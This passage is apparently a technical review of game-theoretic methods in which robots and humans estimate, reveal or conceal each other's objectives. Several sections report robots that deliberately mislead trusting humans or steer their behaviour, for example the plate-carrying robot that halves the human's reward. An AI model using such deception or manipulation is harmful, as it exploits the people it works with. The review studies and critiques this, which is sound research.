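0 = (A − S₁P̂₁)ᵀP₂ + P₂(A − S₁P̂₁) − P₂S₂P₂ + Q̂₂,

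where P̂₁ is the matrix stored at that time and represents what player 2 then expected of player 1. The informed-peer version of the algorithm uses player 1's actual matrix instead.

If both players start with the same pair of estimates and know each other's learning rules, they will always hold the same pair, even without communicating. Each can calculate what the other believes, so neither has to model an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

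This works partly because PACE players don't try to mislead each other. In the first section, player 2 lowered its cost from 2 to 1.87 by acting as if its weight were 5. A PACE player would not try this or suspect its partner of it. The method therefore leads towards the equilibrium of the game with both costs known, but its policies during learning need not be an equilibrium of the game with incomplete information.

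### What the convergence theorem requires

Soltanian and Zhang prove a convergence theorem for two players who both use PACE. The setting already includes several assumptions. Both players know the matrices A, B₁ and B₂, observe the full state and know each other's learning rule and starting estimates. Each player must be able to control the system by itself, and its cost must respond to any motion that would not die out without control. The theorem adds three conditions:

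- the starting estimates give policies that stabilise the system;
- the learning rate is small enough;
- the stored states are persistently exciting.

The estimates then converge exponentially to the true cost parameters, the system stays stable while the players learn, and their policies approach the feedback Nash equilibrium.

The proof tracks the estimation error θ̃, the vector of differences between the estimated and true parameters. Each update multiplies this error by I − αG, where α is the learning rate and the matrix G depends on the stored motion. If G is positive definite and α is less than 2 divided by G's largest eigenvalue, the error shrinks at every step. Soltanian and Zhang find that a longer history speeds up learning for a given α but lowers the limit on α.

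However, these conditions do not guarantee that G is positive definite when a player has several unknown weights. In the two-state steering model, for example, the weight on the product of distance and sideways speed did not affect how the driver steered, so it cannot be estimated from the motion. The proof shows that an error in the estimates affects the predicted motion. That is enough for one unknown number per player, but with several unknowns, different errors must also have distinguishable effects. The theorem therefore needs a restriction on the form of Q, such as the one in Soltanian and Zhang's simulations, which use diagonal matrices with one or two unknown numbers per player.

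### Simulated steering and a simulated arm

In the first simulation, a driver and a machine steer a car together at 30 metres per second. The state contains the errors in the car's position and heading and their rates of change. Each player's cost matrix is a known diagonal matrix multiplied by an unknown number, which is 2 for the driver and 1 for the machine. Soltanian and Zhang ran PACE and its informed-peer version 500 times each, with starting estimates drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, a history of 35 samples and a learning rate of 0.15.

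In all 500 PACE runs, the estimates converged to at least 80 per cent of the true values. With the informed-peer assumption, 85 per cent of the runs failed to converge and became unstable, mostly those that started with large estimation errors. Both versions used the same policies and gradient method, so the comparison isolates the effect of the assumption.

The figure of 85 per cent also depends on the learning rate. In a second set of simulations, Soltanian and Zhang varied the history from 1 to 50 samples and raised the learning rate until the system became unstable. PACE worked over a wider range of settings than the informed-peer method. They suggest that a higher learning rate makes each player's behavior change faster, and that a longer history contains more actions based on outdated beliefs, so both make the informed-peer assumption less accurate. A designer using the informed-peer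 method would presumably choose a learning rate below 0.15, and the 500 runs do not show how often the method would then fail.

In the second simulation, a person and a robot move a 6-kilogram arm between two targets 20 centimetres apart. The target changes every two seconds, so the players keep producing new motion to learn from. Each player has two unknown weights, one on position and one on velocity. Soltanian and Zhang compared PACE and its informed-peer version with the observer that Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. The table shows how many seconds each method took to bring an estimate's error below 10 per cent.

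| Unknown weight | PACE | Informed-peer version | 2019 observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's, on position | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| Person's, on velocity | 7.1 | 9.3 | 19.1 |
| Robot's, on position | 6.2 | 8.1 | 14.0 |
| Robot's, on velocity | 6.7 | 7.1 | 15.2 |

After 40 seconds, all three methods had errors below 0.1 per cent. The informed-peer version reached the right answer because both players kept learning, so its assumption that the partner is informed gradually became true. In such a task, the bias delays learning by a few seconds. The bias matters more when it makes the system unstable before the players have learned, when the interaction is short, or when the partner never learns, like the person in the first example who always expects no help.

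PACE needs a lot of computation to achieve this improvement. With a history of 35 samples, each player solves 70 Riccati equations for the stored times alone, and in the simulations has a hundredth of a second to do so.

### Extending the method to nonlinear games

*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) presents N-PACE, a version for nonlinear games. At each step, a player finds its policy by iterated LQ approximation, using its own true parameter and its current estimate of the other's. It then solves the game again with the two shared estimates to predict what both players would do if those estimates were correct. Finally, it compares the predictions with the actions it observes and updates both estimates.

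N-PACE needs more information than PACE. A PACE player sees only the state and must infer the effect of the other player's force from the motion, whereas an N-PACE player observes the other's actions directly. Two cars can estimate each other's acceleration fairly easily, but a robot holding an object with a person would need a force sensor or a good model of the object to estimate the person's force.

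The update requires the derivative of a policy with respect to the unknown parameter. The exact derivative takes a lot of computation because the solver reaches the policy after many rounds of approximation. N-PACE differentiates only the last LQ game and holds fixed the path around which the solver built that game.

The theoretical result for N-PACE covers costs in which the unknown parameter changes the slope of the cost but not its curvature. A goal position g has this property, because the second derivative of (x − g)² with respect to x is 2 whatever g is. Suppose also that each player's action is a linear function of its own parameter, action = Mθ + S, where M and S depend on the state and on the player's estimate of the other's parameter. Without measurement noise, each N-PACE update then changes player 1's estimation error to

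(I − αMᵀM) × (its previous error).

The error shrinks if the learning rate is small enough and there is persistent excitation. The informed-peer assumption adds to the update a term proportional to the other player's error. If this coupling is strong enough, the estimates may not converge at any learning rate.

One of the three simulations fits this type of cost at least approximately. In it, a person and an automatic pilot land a spacecraft together. The person controls its rotation and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the pilot controls its thrust and knows only the vertical position. Soltanian and Zhang simulated a single landing scenario, in which N-PACE landed closer to the site than the informed-peer method and gave both players lower costs. The informed-peer estimates overshot considerably. The other two simulations involve cars with unknown weights on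 keeping their distance. These weights change the curvature of the cost, so the convergence result doesn't apply to them.

### Acting so that the other player learns faster

A player who can simulate the other's learning can also choose actions that speed it up. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for one informed player who demonstrates its objective to a learner, but in N-PACE both players can do it while they are still learning themselves. Soltanian and Zhang add a signalling term to player k's cost:

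Jₖ + η(θ̂ₖ − θₖ)².

Here θₖ is the player's true parameter, θ̂ₖ is the other player's estimate of it after the next update, and η is the weight on being understood. Soltanian and Zhang include only the next update. Ideally, the player would plan its influence on the other's beliefs over the whole game, but every future update involves solving another game.

In the scalar game, a player would signal by exaggerating. Suppose both players again start with estimates of 3, and player 1 moves its estimate only halfway towards what it observes. Player 2, whose true weight is 8, would normally use a gain of 2, which would raise player 1's estimate to 5.5. Player 2 can raise it to 8 at once by acting as if its weight were 13, which takes a gain of 2.74. This works only if player 2 is right about how player 1 learns. If player 1 instead accepts each observation in full, it will conclude that the weight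 is 13.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger η never increases the estimation error after the next update. Let C₁ and E₁ be the player's task cost and the other's estimation error when the signalling weight is η₁, and C₂ and E₂ the same quantities for a larger weight η₂. Each action is the best one for its own weight, so

C₂ + η₂E₂ ≤ C₁ + η₂E₁ and C₁ + η₁E₁ ≤ C₂ + η₁E₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives (η₂ − η₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≤ 0, so E₂ cannot be larger than E₁. The inequality on the right also implies that C₂ is at least as large as C₁, so the player's planned task cost stays the same or rises. Soltanian and Zhang's conclusion that communicating intent "never hurts" is therefore true only of the estimation error. The result holds for one step with the state, the beliefs and the other player's action fixed, and does not cover the game as a whole.

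The signalling term also assumes that a player wants to be understood. A designer can build the term into a robot, but a player who would benefit from hiding its objective has no reason to add it.

### Three hundred intersections

In the largest test of N-PACE, two cars approach an intersection at right angles, and each can only accelerate or brake. Neither knows how much weight the other puts on keeping a safe distance. Soltanian and Zhang drew 300 pairs of weights at random and simulated every pair with each method. Their worst-case planner chooses the action with the lowest cost under the least favourable weight in the range, without estimating the other car's weight.

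| Method | Collisions in 300 runs | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights known | 0 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Informed-peer assumption | 13 | 4.92 | 1.59 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 4.86 | 1.60 |
| N-PACE, signalling weight 0.1 | 1 | 5.42 | 1.52 |
| N-PACE, signalling weight 1 | 0 | 5.44 | 1.50 |
| N-PACE, signalling weight 10 | 0 | 5.45 | 1.49 |
| Worst-case planning | 2 | 6.23 | 1.65 |

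The fall from 13 collisions to 4 is probably not due to chance. Both methods were tested on the same 300 pairs, so the appropriate test uses only the pairs that collided under one method and not the other. The P value is between 0.004 and 0.05, depending on how many of N-PACE's four collisions involved pairs that also collided under the informed-peer assumption.

There were too few collisions to show which of the safer methods is safest. Even the difference between N-PACE's four collisions and none with a signalling weight of 1 has a P value of 0.125, and the difference between two collisions and none is weaker still. No collisions in 300 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent, which would be far too high for real traffic. Better evidence for signalling comes from the estimation errors, which fell faster with larger signalling weights, and from the crossing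 times, which were about the same as when the cars knew each other's objective weights. However, the cars used about 12 per cent more control effort with signalling than with N-PACE alone. Worst-case planning used 28 per cent more and was the slowest method.

The first version of the paper, Soltanian and Zhang's *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025), reports 12 collisions for the informed-peer method instead of 13. It attributes N-PACE's four collisions to the estimates' limited convergence speed. An unbiased method can still be too slow if the cars reach the intersection before learning enough about each other.

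### Misjudging how the other player learns

PACE and N-PACE assume that the player knows how the partner learns and what it believed at the start, instead of assuming that the partner is informed. This assumption can also be wrong. In the scalar game, suppose the person knows that the robot's gain is 1 and responds with a gain of 2. If the robot thinks the person expects no help, it will infer a weight of 2² + 0 = 4, half the true value. The informed-peer assumption would have given the correct weight.

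Soltanian and Zhang tested such mistakes in a simulation of one car merging in front of another. Each car initially believed that the other put a weight of 100 on keeping its distance. The true weights were 5 for the car already in the lane and 80 for the merging car. In 50 runs, each car misjudged the other's starting estimate by up to 70 per cent, taking it to be between 30 and 170. N-PACE converged to the true weights in every run and did better than the informed-peer method. With larger errors, the estimates began to diverge.

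In another 50 runs, each car misjudged the other's initial uncertainty by up to 55 per cent. This uncertainty determines how quickly a car learns, so each car was also wrong about the other's learning speed. N-PACE again converged in every run.

These results show that N-PACE does not need exact knowledge of the other car's starting point, but they come from a single traffic situation with fixed true weights. The situation was also hard for the informed-peer method. The car in the lane assumed that the merging car already knew its weight of 5, when the merging car's starting estimate was 100. This 95 per cent error was larger than any in the N-PACE runs. Although the cars were wrong about a starting estimate or an initial uncertainty, they were always right about the form of the learning rule.

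Soltanian and Zhang argue that it is reasonable to assume robots know each other's learning rules when one designer has built them to work together. But that designer could usually have the robots send each other their cost parameters directly. The method is more useful when the robots cannot communicate, as in Soltanian and Zhang's example of drones that avoid radio contact for security reasons.

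For work with people, they suggest learning the person's learning rule from data, for example by training neural networks on recorded interactions. No people took part in the tests of PACE or N-PACE. The "human" in the steering, arm and landing simulations was a program that estimated the machine's cost parameter by a rule the machine knew. The via-point experiment suggested that real people may not estimate a cost parameter at all, in which case a robot would have no estimate to track. The scalar game suggests a simpler alternative, because the correction there requires only the gain that the person expects from the robot. A robot might be able to measure this expected gain by briefly changing its behavior and recording how the person reacts before they adapt.

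## An informed player who reveals or conceals its objective

N-PACE's signalling term covers only the next update. Planning further ahead is easier when one player already knows every objective. That player can treat its partner's estimate as another quantity that its actions change, like the position of a load, and plan for it until the end of the task. Li and colleagues use this idea in their 2024 work on intent demonstration to make a player teach its objective. A player can also use the same calculation to hide its objective or convince its partner of a false one.

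### Planning over the load and the estimate together

Let player 1 be informed, and let θ* be its goal, which player 2 does not know. Player 2 keeps a single estimate θ̂ and acts as it would at the equilibrium of a game in which θ̂ were correct. At that equilibrium, player 1 would apply K_x x + K_θ θ̂, where the matrices K_x and K_θ come from solving the game beforehand. Player 2 compares this prediction with the action u₁ that it observes, and corrects its estimate by a gradient step of size α:

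θ̂⁺ = θ̂ + αK_θᵀ(u₁ − K_x x − K_θ θ̂).

The right-hand side contains only x, θ̂ and u₁, each multiplied by a known matrix. Player 2's own action is also linear in x and θ̂. If player 1 stacks x, θ̂ and θ* into one long vector, that vector therefore obeys linear dynamics with u₁ as the only input. Player 1 minimises

ρ₁ × (task cost) + ρ₂ × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²,

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are weights that the designer chooses, and this cost is quadratic in the same vector. Player 1 thus faces an ordinary LQ control problem with a single controller. When the motion or the learning rule is nonlinear, as with a Bayesian learner, Li and colleagues use iterated LQ approximation instead.

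The calculation avoids a regress of beliefs about beliefs because player 2 assumes that player 1 does not choose actions to influence player 2's beliefs. In Hexner's pursuit game, by contrast, the uninformed player accounts for the other player's incentive to hide the target.

### How fast the partner learns

Suppose player 1 simply plays the equilibrium action for its true goal, u₁ = K_x x + K_θ θ*. Putting this into the update and subtracting θ* from both sides gives

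θ̂⁺ − θ* = (I − αK_θᵀK_θ)(θ̂ − θ*).

N-PACE's error follows a recursion of the same form. If the largest singular value of the matrix in the first bracket always stays below some constant c < 1, the estimate converges exponentially. This bound requires K_θᵀK_θ to be positive definite, so player 1 needs at least as many inputs as θ has unknown entries. Li and colleagues call this assumption strong and point out that teaching can also work without it.

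The proof guarantees fast learning even if player 1 does not try to teach. Deliberate teaching speeds up learning through exaggeration, as in N-PACE's signalling. Exaggeration takes effort and may disturb the task, so the best amount depends on ρ₁ and ρ₂.

### When it pays not to be understood

Li and colleagues' second result gives a condition under which a player who cares only about the task (ρ₂ = 0) does strictly better than it would in a game where everyone knows its objective.

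Suppose player 2's estimate is correct at the start. If player 1 plays its usual equilibrium actions, they match player 2's predictions, so the estimate stays correct and player 1's cost is the same as in the game with known objectives. Player 1 can therefore do at least that well. It can do better if, at some point on the equilibrium path, the gradient of its task cost with respect to its remaining actions is nonzero, taking into account their effect on player 2's estimate. A small change in those actions would then lower the cost.

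In the scalar game, the player with a weight of 8 could lower its cost by acting as if its weight were 5. Even a slight pretence helps. If this player lowers its gain from 2 to 1.9, a partner who is learning will infer a weight of about 7.5 and raise its own gain from 1 to 1.03. The informed player's cost then falls from 2 to 1.98, whereas it would have risen to 2.002 if the partner had not reacted.

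Li and colleagues call this result "strategic intent demonstration", but in the proof the partner's estimate of Player 1's objective is already correct, and Player 1 gains by making it less accurate. Player 1 then has the advantage of a Stackelberg leader without having to announce a commitment.

### Two real arms and three simulated people

In the only hardware test, two robot arms had to lift a pot by its two handles. The left arm knew its target handle. The right arm had to take the other one, but its initial estimate was that the left arm would reach for the middle. Li and colleagues compared their method with a passive version, in which the informed player follows its ordinary equilibrium policy while the other learns. Even a small weight on teaching made the right arm learn faster. With a larger weight, the left arm exaggerated its movement and the right arm went straight to its own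 handle. The method computed each action within a tenth of a second.

The other three tests were simulations in which the informed player was a "human" who followed the computed policy. In the first, a pilot and an autopilot landed a spacecraft together. Only the pilot knew the landing site, which moved from 25 to 50 on the horizontal axis halfway through. The pilot's policy took the goal as an input, so the pilot could convey the new site without recomputing the policy, and the autopilot learned it faster than in the passive game.

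In the second simulation, a driver led two automated cars to a lane that only the driver knew. The driver had no explicit reward for teaching, but still had a lower cost than in the passive game for every target lane tested.

The third simulation shows most clearly that the informed player teaches only when the benefit justifies the effort. A human and a robot moved a table that started at an angle of 0.6 radians, and the robot's initial belief about the desired angle had a mean of 0.1. When the human wanted 1.1 radians, correcting the robot's belief was worth the effort. When the human wanted 0.3, close to the starting angle, the human concentrated on turning the table, and the robot's belief converged more slowly than in the passive game. In both cases the table reached the desired angle sooner and the human's cost was lower.

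These simulations test the calculation but not its use with people, who would not follow a computed teaching policy. The method would suit a robot that knows the objectives and works with a person who does not. The robot would need to know the person's initial estimate and learning rule. Li and colleagues suggest replanning at every step to reduce the effect of errors in either.

### A person who takes the robot at face value

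Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, had already studied a robot in that position. Their robot knows both objectives, and the human knows only their own. The robot can choose its actions in four ways:

- as if the human already knew its objective, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium;
- as if it could make the human believe anything;
- as if the human were fully rational and knew that the robot was reasoning about their beliefs;
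- as if the human were "trusting", and interpreted each action as that of a robot with nothing to hide.

The trusting human makes the informed-peer assumption about the robot, and the robot exploits the resulting bias.

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a human and a robot set a table over two rounds. In each round, one of them can carry up to two plates. Each gains 1 for every plate on the table at the end, and carrying u plates in a round costs 0.2u² for the robot and 0.25u² for the human. At the Nash equilibrium, the robot carries all four plates, so it earns 2.4 and the human earns 4.

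A second plate raises the effort penalty from θ to 4θ, where θ is the robot's weight on effort, so a robot that isn't concealing its objective brings two plates whenever θ is below 1/3. If the robot brings only one, the trusting human infers that θ is above 1/3 and carries two plates in the next round. The robot then earns 2.8 and the human 2.

Losey and Sadigh also simulated an LQ game in which a human and a robot push a table along a track. The robot, planning for a trusting human, began by pulling the table away from the goal. The human concluded that the robot's objective heavily penalized effort, so the human took over the pushing. Although the robot used more force than under the Nash or optimistic strategies, its total cost was lower because the table ended closer to the goal, and the human's cost was also lower.

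This mutual gain depends on the human's initial estimate. The robot's true weight on effort averaged 5, but the human initially put it at 0.05 to 0.15 and so expected far too much help. Raising that estimate moved it towards the truth, at least at first. In the plate example, the robot moved the human's estimate away from the truth, which left the human worse off. The strategy can also hurt the robot. When simulated humans did not learn from its actions, the robot wasted effort pulling the table away from the goal, and the simpler strategies could do better.

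Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pendulum with help from a virtual robot. One version of the robot always pushed the pendulum upright, and the other pushed it off balance at the start. With the second version, people controlled the pendulum for more of the time (P < 0.001) but kept it upright for less of the time (P < 0.05). They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.5 and 5.1 out of 7, yet they wrongly believed that the second robot's objective was not to keep the pendulum upright. This false belief is stronger evidence for the model than the extra involvement, because a pendulum that starts to fall needs more attention whatever people think of the robot's objective.

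### Partners with the same goal

A robot may also have reason to conceal information from a human who shares its objective. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) consider a human and a robot with the same reward, where only the robot knows whether its type is "capable" or "confused" (limited in what it can do). They call the robot fully opaque if the human ends with the same belief about its type whatever that type is and whatever the human does, and rationally opaque if this holds when the human acts optimally.

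In one example, a human and a robot share one position on a line from 0 to 2. Ending at 0 earns 1 and ending at 2 earns 2. At each of five time steps, the human can move the pair by 0.2 in either direction or do nothing. A capable robot can move them by 0.1 in either direction, but a confused robot can only move them 0.1 to the left. They start at 0.6, and the human thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable. The human could reach 2 with a capable robot, but always heading for 2 would earn only 0.4 on average, while going left would earn 1 for certain. The best policy for both types of robot is to go left at once, so the human never learns which type it is.

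If the starting point is 1.0, the robot is only rationally opaque. Both types still go left when the human does, but if the human goes right, the capable robot switches direction, which reveals its type.

Opacity is optimal in the first example partly because the human learns slowly. If the five time steps allow five moves, a human who recognised the robot's type from a single move could go right once, watch the robot, and then head for whichever end was reachable, earning 1.2 on average. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity was optimal from fewer starting points when the human learned faster or the interaction lasted longer.

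In tests of the idea, 30 people shared control of a car online and 13 built block towers with a real robot arm. The transparent robot received a bonus for revealing its type. Builders correctly identified the transparent robot's type 75 per cent of the time and the opaque robot's type 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Both groups earned higher rewards with the opaque robot, and neither group clearly preferred either robot.

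The tower scoring strongly favoured an opaque partner. In each round, the pair gained 0.5 if they chose the same block and lost 0.5 otherwise, while each taller block added 0.1. A mismatch instead of a match therefore lowered the score by 1, more than the 0.6 that a tower of six taller blocks could add. An opaque robot chose the same blocks whatever its type, which made it easier to match. The experiment supports opacity in short tasks where coordination matters more than knowing what the partner can do.

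### Learning how people learn

All these robots start with an assumption about how the person learns. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the learning rule from data. At each moment, the person has an internal model θ_H, such as an idea of how quickly a robot arm responds, and acts almost optimally for that model. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the person's commands are normally distributed with mean −K(θ_H)x, where the gain K comes from the single-player Riccati equation.

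θ_H cannot be observed directly, so the method trains a neural network to predict how θ_H changes after each observation. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded commands under the resulting gains, which requires the derivative of the Riccati solution with respect to θ_H. This derivative has a known formula. The robot then plans over the physical state and the predicted θ_H together, as Li and colleagues' informed player does. The method is not a full game because the person in this model, unlike that player's partner, plans as if the robot will do nothing.

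Tian and colleagues trained the network on data from 12 people who steered a robot arm with hand gestures, and tested the robot with 10 others. The arm consistently drifted in one direction, and participants had to learn to compensate. When teaching, the robot first exaggerated the drift. People's commands then came closer to the optimal ones than when they learned alone (P = 0.001). But they did not report better performance (P = 0.689) or a better understanding of the arm (P = 0.299), perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The robot modified people's commands throughout, so the result does not show how well they would have steered without it.

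The same method changed a simulated human's goal. The human wanted to put an object in one of three trays and had not noticed that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with little intervention, not for changing the human's mind. It still pushed hard at the start, because persuading the human early meant less work later. A robot whose model left out human learning eventually gave up and followed the human's commands.

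A robot can also learn people's goals by influencing what they do. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot steers people towards states in which their actions are more informative about those goals.

### Influence that wears off

People who meet the same robot many times may stop responding as predicted. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard game-based strategy lost its effect as people learned to anticipate it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, in which an automated car planned as a Stackelberg leader to make drivers slow down. Over 36 encounters, 45 online participants became less likely to yield, and 10 people in a driving simulator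 got further along the road (both P < 0.001).

The 2025 framework counts the robot's behaviour as influence only if it changes what the person does and raises the robot's reward. It models the person as having a hidden current strategy, such as driving defensively, and a hidden, slowly changing rule for switching strategies. The robot maintains a belief about both and uses it to plan. A simplified version adds a reward for keeping the person uncertain about the robot's objective, the reverse of Li and colleagues' teaching term.

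In one experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. With the simplified controller, the drone switched unpredictably between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings with each controller, it had to back away less than it did with the Stackelberg strategy. In another experiment, 20 people drove beside an automated car 30 times with each controller in each of two settings. Only the full framework kept slowing them down. Adding random noise to the Stackelberg strategy did not work as well, so unpredictability alone was not enough. The statistical tests treated repeated encounters with one person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results.

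Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, object that this unpredictability makes people trust the robot less. Their controller can favour predictable, accommodating merges or unpredictable ones that make the other driver yield. An adaptive version switches to the unpredictable style when fewer than three of its last five merges succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to give way. Thirty people drove through 20 merges with each version in a simulator and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

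| Style of merging | Median trust | Median comfort | Median unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Drivers trusted the adaptive car more than the unpredictable one, but it made them just as uneasy and held them back about as much (P = 0.811). Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive controller on a real vehicle, which merged ten times in front of a human-driven one. They tested a car that was both assertive and predictable only in simulation, where it had hardly more influence than an accommodating car. The simulation's design partly produced that result, because the simulated driver became aggressive whenever the car stayed predictable for long.

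### Whose interests the influence serves

Losey and Sadigh defend letting robots influence people by pointing to rehabilitation, where patients can come to depend on a robot that helps too much. A robot that appears less interested in the task may get them to do more of it. Sagheb and colleagues add that robots will influence people whether or not designers intend it. Their example is a car that keeps merging in front of people and gradually makes them more aggressive. They argue that a robot can regulate such effects if it models them.

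Both arguments support influence that serves the person, and *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) uses the same criterion to distinguish support from manipulation. It argues that evaluators must compare the influence with the person's goals as well as the designer's, and that the risk grows as interactions accumulate. The plate-carrying robot clearly fails this test because it halves the human's reward to raise its own by 0.4. The long-term driving experiments have a similar problem, since participants scored points for progress along the road and the car earned its reward by slowing them down. Tian and colleagues' robot passes when it teaches people to steer the arm.

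The simulated trays are a harder case because Tian and colleagues assume that the robot "knows best". If it is wrong about which tray has room, a person who notices the pressure can resist, but one who doesn't may adopt the robot's mistake. They also acknowledge that if people have a bias that the model leaves out, the network's estimate of how they learn will absorb that bias, and the robot may influence them in unintended ways. Asking people may not reveal such problems, since the pendulum participants felt they understood a robot that had misled them, and the arm participants did not notice that they had improved.

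Mun and colleagues respond by making transparency part of the robot's objective, but in their experiment more transparency meant less influence. Designers could also tell people that a robot may act in order to change their beliefs, which would make a trusting partner more like Losey and Sadigh's rational one. In the plate example, this protects a human who is already fairly confident that the robot finds carrying easy. One missing plate does not change that human's mind, and the robot carries all four. But a rational human who initially considers every effort weight from 0 to 1.5 equally likely still ends up carrying two plates.

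## People facing a machine that adapts to them

The robots in the previous section influenced people by modelling how people learn. A machine can also change what people do without such a model, through the rule it uses to adapt. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) demonstrated this in three experiments in which a person and a machine each controlled a single number.

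Their game is static, so nothing has mass or speed, and both costs depend only on the two current actions, which the players keep revising. It is still relevant to LQ differential games because, in discrete time, each step of an LQ game is a static quadratic game of this kind once the costs of the later steps are known. The machine's policies are also linear rules, and their slope acts much like a gain.

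### One game with several possible outcomes

The person's action h is the horizontal position of a cursor, between −1 and 1. The machine's action is m. The costs are

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

for the person and

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

for the machine. A bar on the screen showed the person's current cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. People saw neither the machine's action nor its cost.

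If m stays fixed, the person's best action is h = m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine's best action is m = h. Both conditions hold at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If the machine always follows with m = h and the person allows for this, the person minimises

c_H(h, h) = 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096,

which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
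|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's ideal point | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Changing only the machine's speed

In the first experiment, the machine descended its own cost 60 times a second:

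m⁺ = m − α(m − h).

Twenty people recruited online each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates α. At α = 0 the machine held its Nash action of −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person immediately. The program swapped left and right at random between trials so that people could not memorise a good position.

Theory predicts the Nash action, h = −0.2, at α = 0 and the Stackelberg action, h = 0.2, at α = 1. The reported effect sizes imply averages of about −0.18 and 0.19. Neither average differed significantly from the predicted action (P = 0.20 at α = 0 and P = 0.49 at α = 1), and each was far from the other equilibrium.

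The shift comes from what people discover when they try a small movement. At the Nash equilibrium, moving slightly to the right barely changes the person's cost if the machine stays put. If the machine follows, its own movement lowers the person's cost at a rate of 0.32 per unit, so the person keeps going. Suppose the machine closes a fraction φ of the gap while the person tests a movement. The person then settles at

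h = (22φ − 10)/(50 + 10φ),

which runs from −0.2 at φ = 0 to 0.2 at φ = 1. If a test takes half a second, φ is about 0.09 at α = 0.003 and 0.96 at α = 0.1.

A person who followed the slope of their own cost while treating the machine's current action as fixed would end at the Nash equilibrium no matter how fast the machine adapted. People therefore seem to respond to the total effect of their movements, including the machine's reaction. They become leaders because the machine reacts quickly, even if they don't know its cost.

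The condition with α = 0 is weak evidence for Nash play, because the machine's action was fixed at its equilibrium value and people only had to find the lowest point of a curve. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They gave the players two-dimensional actions and tested 30 people in each version of the game. The median action was near the Nash equilibrium at α = 0.001, near zero at 0.01 and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1.

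Another 30 people were given a small map around the cursor, which showed what nearby actions would cost if the machine did not move. A Nash player uses this information, and people's actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium. However, the program recorded data 60 times a second without the map and 24 times a second with it. If the machine also updated at those rates, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly with the map, which would produce a similar shift at the slower settings.

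### Estimating how the person reacts

The machine's second rule uses a conjectural variation, which is a player's belief about how much the other player's action would change if its own changed slightly. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player expects the other to react. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, only the leader expects a reaction. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, both players expect a reaction, both expectations are correct, and each player acts optimally given its own.

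Twenty new participants played ten pairs of 20-second trials. The machine used the policy m = Lh in one trial of each pair and m = Lh + δ in the other, where δ is a small constant. It divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own to get the person's reaction s. It then minimised its cost on the assumption that h changes by s for every unit change in m, which gives a new slope

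L⁺ = (1 − 2s)/(1 − s).

The machine started from L = 1. A person who responds optimally to that policy has s = −0.2, so the next slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. The two slopes after that are 1.26 and 1.30, and the sequence approaches 1.35.

By the last round, the machine's slope averaged about 1.31 (predicted 1.35) and the person's reaction averaged about −0.49 (predicted −0.54). Neither difference was significant. The actions had moved about two thirds of the way from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the new one, but still differed significantly from the prediction (P = 0.02 for each player).

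Here, learning how the person reacts more than doubles the machine's predicted cost, from 0.020 to 0.043, and lowers the person's from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine's calculation treats the person's reaction as fixed, but the person adjusts to each new slope.

### Bringing the person to the machine's preferred point

The third rule accounts for that adjustment. The machine's cost is lowest at h = m = 0, and every policy of the form m = Lh passes through that point, so the machine only has to choose L to make h = 0 the person's best choice.

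Near zero, a small movement ε to the right directly raises the person's cost by (2/15)ε. The machine responds by moving Lε, which lowers the person's cost by (22/75)Lε. The two effects cancel when L = 5/11. The person would gain by moving right under a steeper policy, or left under a slightly shallower one. This is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, and the follower picks the best action under that rule. The method can also reach other targets if the person's cost there depends on the machine's action and the target is a minimum of that cost along the policy line.

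Chasnov and colleagues' machine found the slope by trial and error, though a machine given c_H could calculate it. It played m = Lh in one trial and a slightly steeper policy in the next, compared its own costs, and changed L in the direction that lowered them. This again took ten pairs of 20-second trials, with 20 new participants.

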